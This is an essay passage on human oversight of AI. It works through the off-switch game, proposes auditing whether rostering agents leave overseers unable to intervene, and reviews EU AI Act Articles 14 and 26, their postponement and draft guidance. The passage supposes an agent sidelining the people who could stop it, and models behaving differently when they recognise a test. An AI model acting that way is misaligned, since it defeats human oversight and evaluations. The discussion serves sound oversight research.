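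*The Veto Variable* treats the "off-switch game" of Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell as the strongest reply to its conjecture. In this model, an agent that is unsure what people want has a reason to keep a person who can switch it off, because it can learn from her decision. Suppose the agent estimates that an action has a 60% chance of being worth 10 and a 40% chance of being worth −20. Acting alone is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 on average. If the person reliably stops the action when it would be bad, the average is 0.6 × 10 = 6, so the agent does better with her there.

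The advantage disappears if the agent is certain that the action is good. If it is sure the action is worth 10, and the person wrongly stops one good action in ten, her presence lowers the average value from 10 to 9. The audit should therefore cover both routine shifts and shifts with ambiguous instructions, because an agent might keep people close enough to intervene in only one of them.

No evaluation published in 2026 seems to have made this comparison. *ShutdownMod* tests obedience to a stop request, and AgentMonBench tests monitors. Biyani and colleagues found that outside judges had much more difficulty recognising tests as tests when they were built from real developers' sessions rather than from benchmarks. Models may behave differently when they recognise a test, so an auditor should build the paired shifts from real allocation logs.

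### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act's main rule on human oversight, whose current text is on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to oversight must be able to understand the system's limits, monitor it, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system in a safe state. The design must also help them stay aware of the tendency to rely on the system too much.

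Article 26 covers *deployers*, the organisations that use a system. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, they must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also follow the provider's instructions, keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months and tell workers before using a high-risk system at work. Six months of logs would be enough for a replay if the logs include the allocations.

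Neither article applies yet in December 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed both and entered into force on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* page. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include employment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by Annex I. Systems already on the market by then will generally be exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

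The new prohibitions that took effect on 2 December 2026 cover sexual images made without consent and child sexual abuse material. The closest duty already in force is weak. It requires providers and deployers to take measures to support their staff's knowledge of AI.

Even after Articles 14 and 26 start to apply, they will not cover many allocators. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treat software as high-risk if it assigns tasks according to individual behaviour or personal traits, such as punctuality or performance ratings. Software that uses only availability or a required qualification is not in this category, and software that assigns work by distance generally is not either. Yet a scheduling program would use these same facts to send a free, qualified operator away from her panel.

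Other categories cover some of the gap. Annex III includes the dispatch of emergency services, so an AI version of London's 1992 system would probably be high-risk. It also covers safety components of critical infrastructure, but according to Regulation 2026/1744, a system meant solely for service efficiency or performance optimisation has no safety function. The Act classifies systems by their intended purpose, and sidelining operators is usually unintended. Having a supervisor approve each assignment would not change the classification.

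The guidelines will not be binding even in their final form, according to *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, a commentary by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte. The firm found no formal timetable for adopting them, but the compliance company Secure Privacy reported that the Commission had promised a final version by the end of 2026.

Under the draft, AI that monitors or evaluates workers' performance or behaviour is high-risk unless it is used solely for safety. A company that uses AI to measure its overseers' attention could therefore make the tool high-risk by using the results in appraisals.

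If an allocator is high-risk, Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee the allocator itself. A company could give a manager a working stop button for its rostering agent and still let the agent leave the control room unstaffed. Article 26 is more relevant when the people on the roster oversee another high-risk AI system. The company must then give them the necessary support, which could reasonably include time and access, but it remains free to organise its own resources when carrying out the provider's oversight measures.

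Whether a roster breaches Article 26 therefore depends largely on the provider's instructions. If they require that a trained person be able to stop the system within three minutes, a roster that makes this impossible would probably be a breach. If they require only a trained person, the company could argue that it is free to decide where she works.

A European standard, now in draft, may make such instructions more precise. *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), published by the German standards organisation DIN, has sections on "reaction timeframe", "overload and conflict", "review of oversight assignments" and testing for automation bias. DIN accepted public comments on the draft until 7 October 2026. If the final standard requires providers to state a reaction time, deployers could use intervention coverage to show that their rosters meet it.
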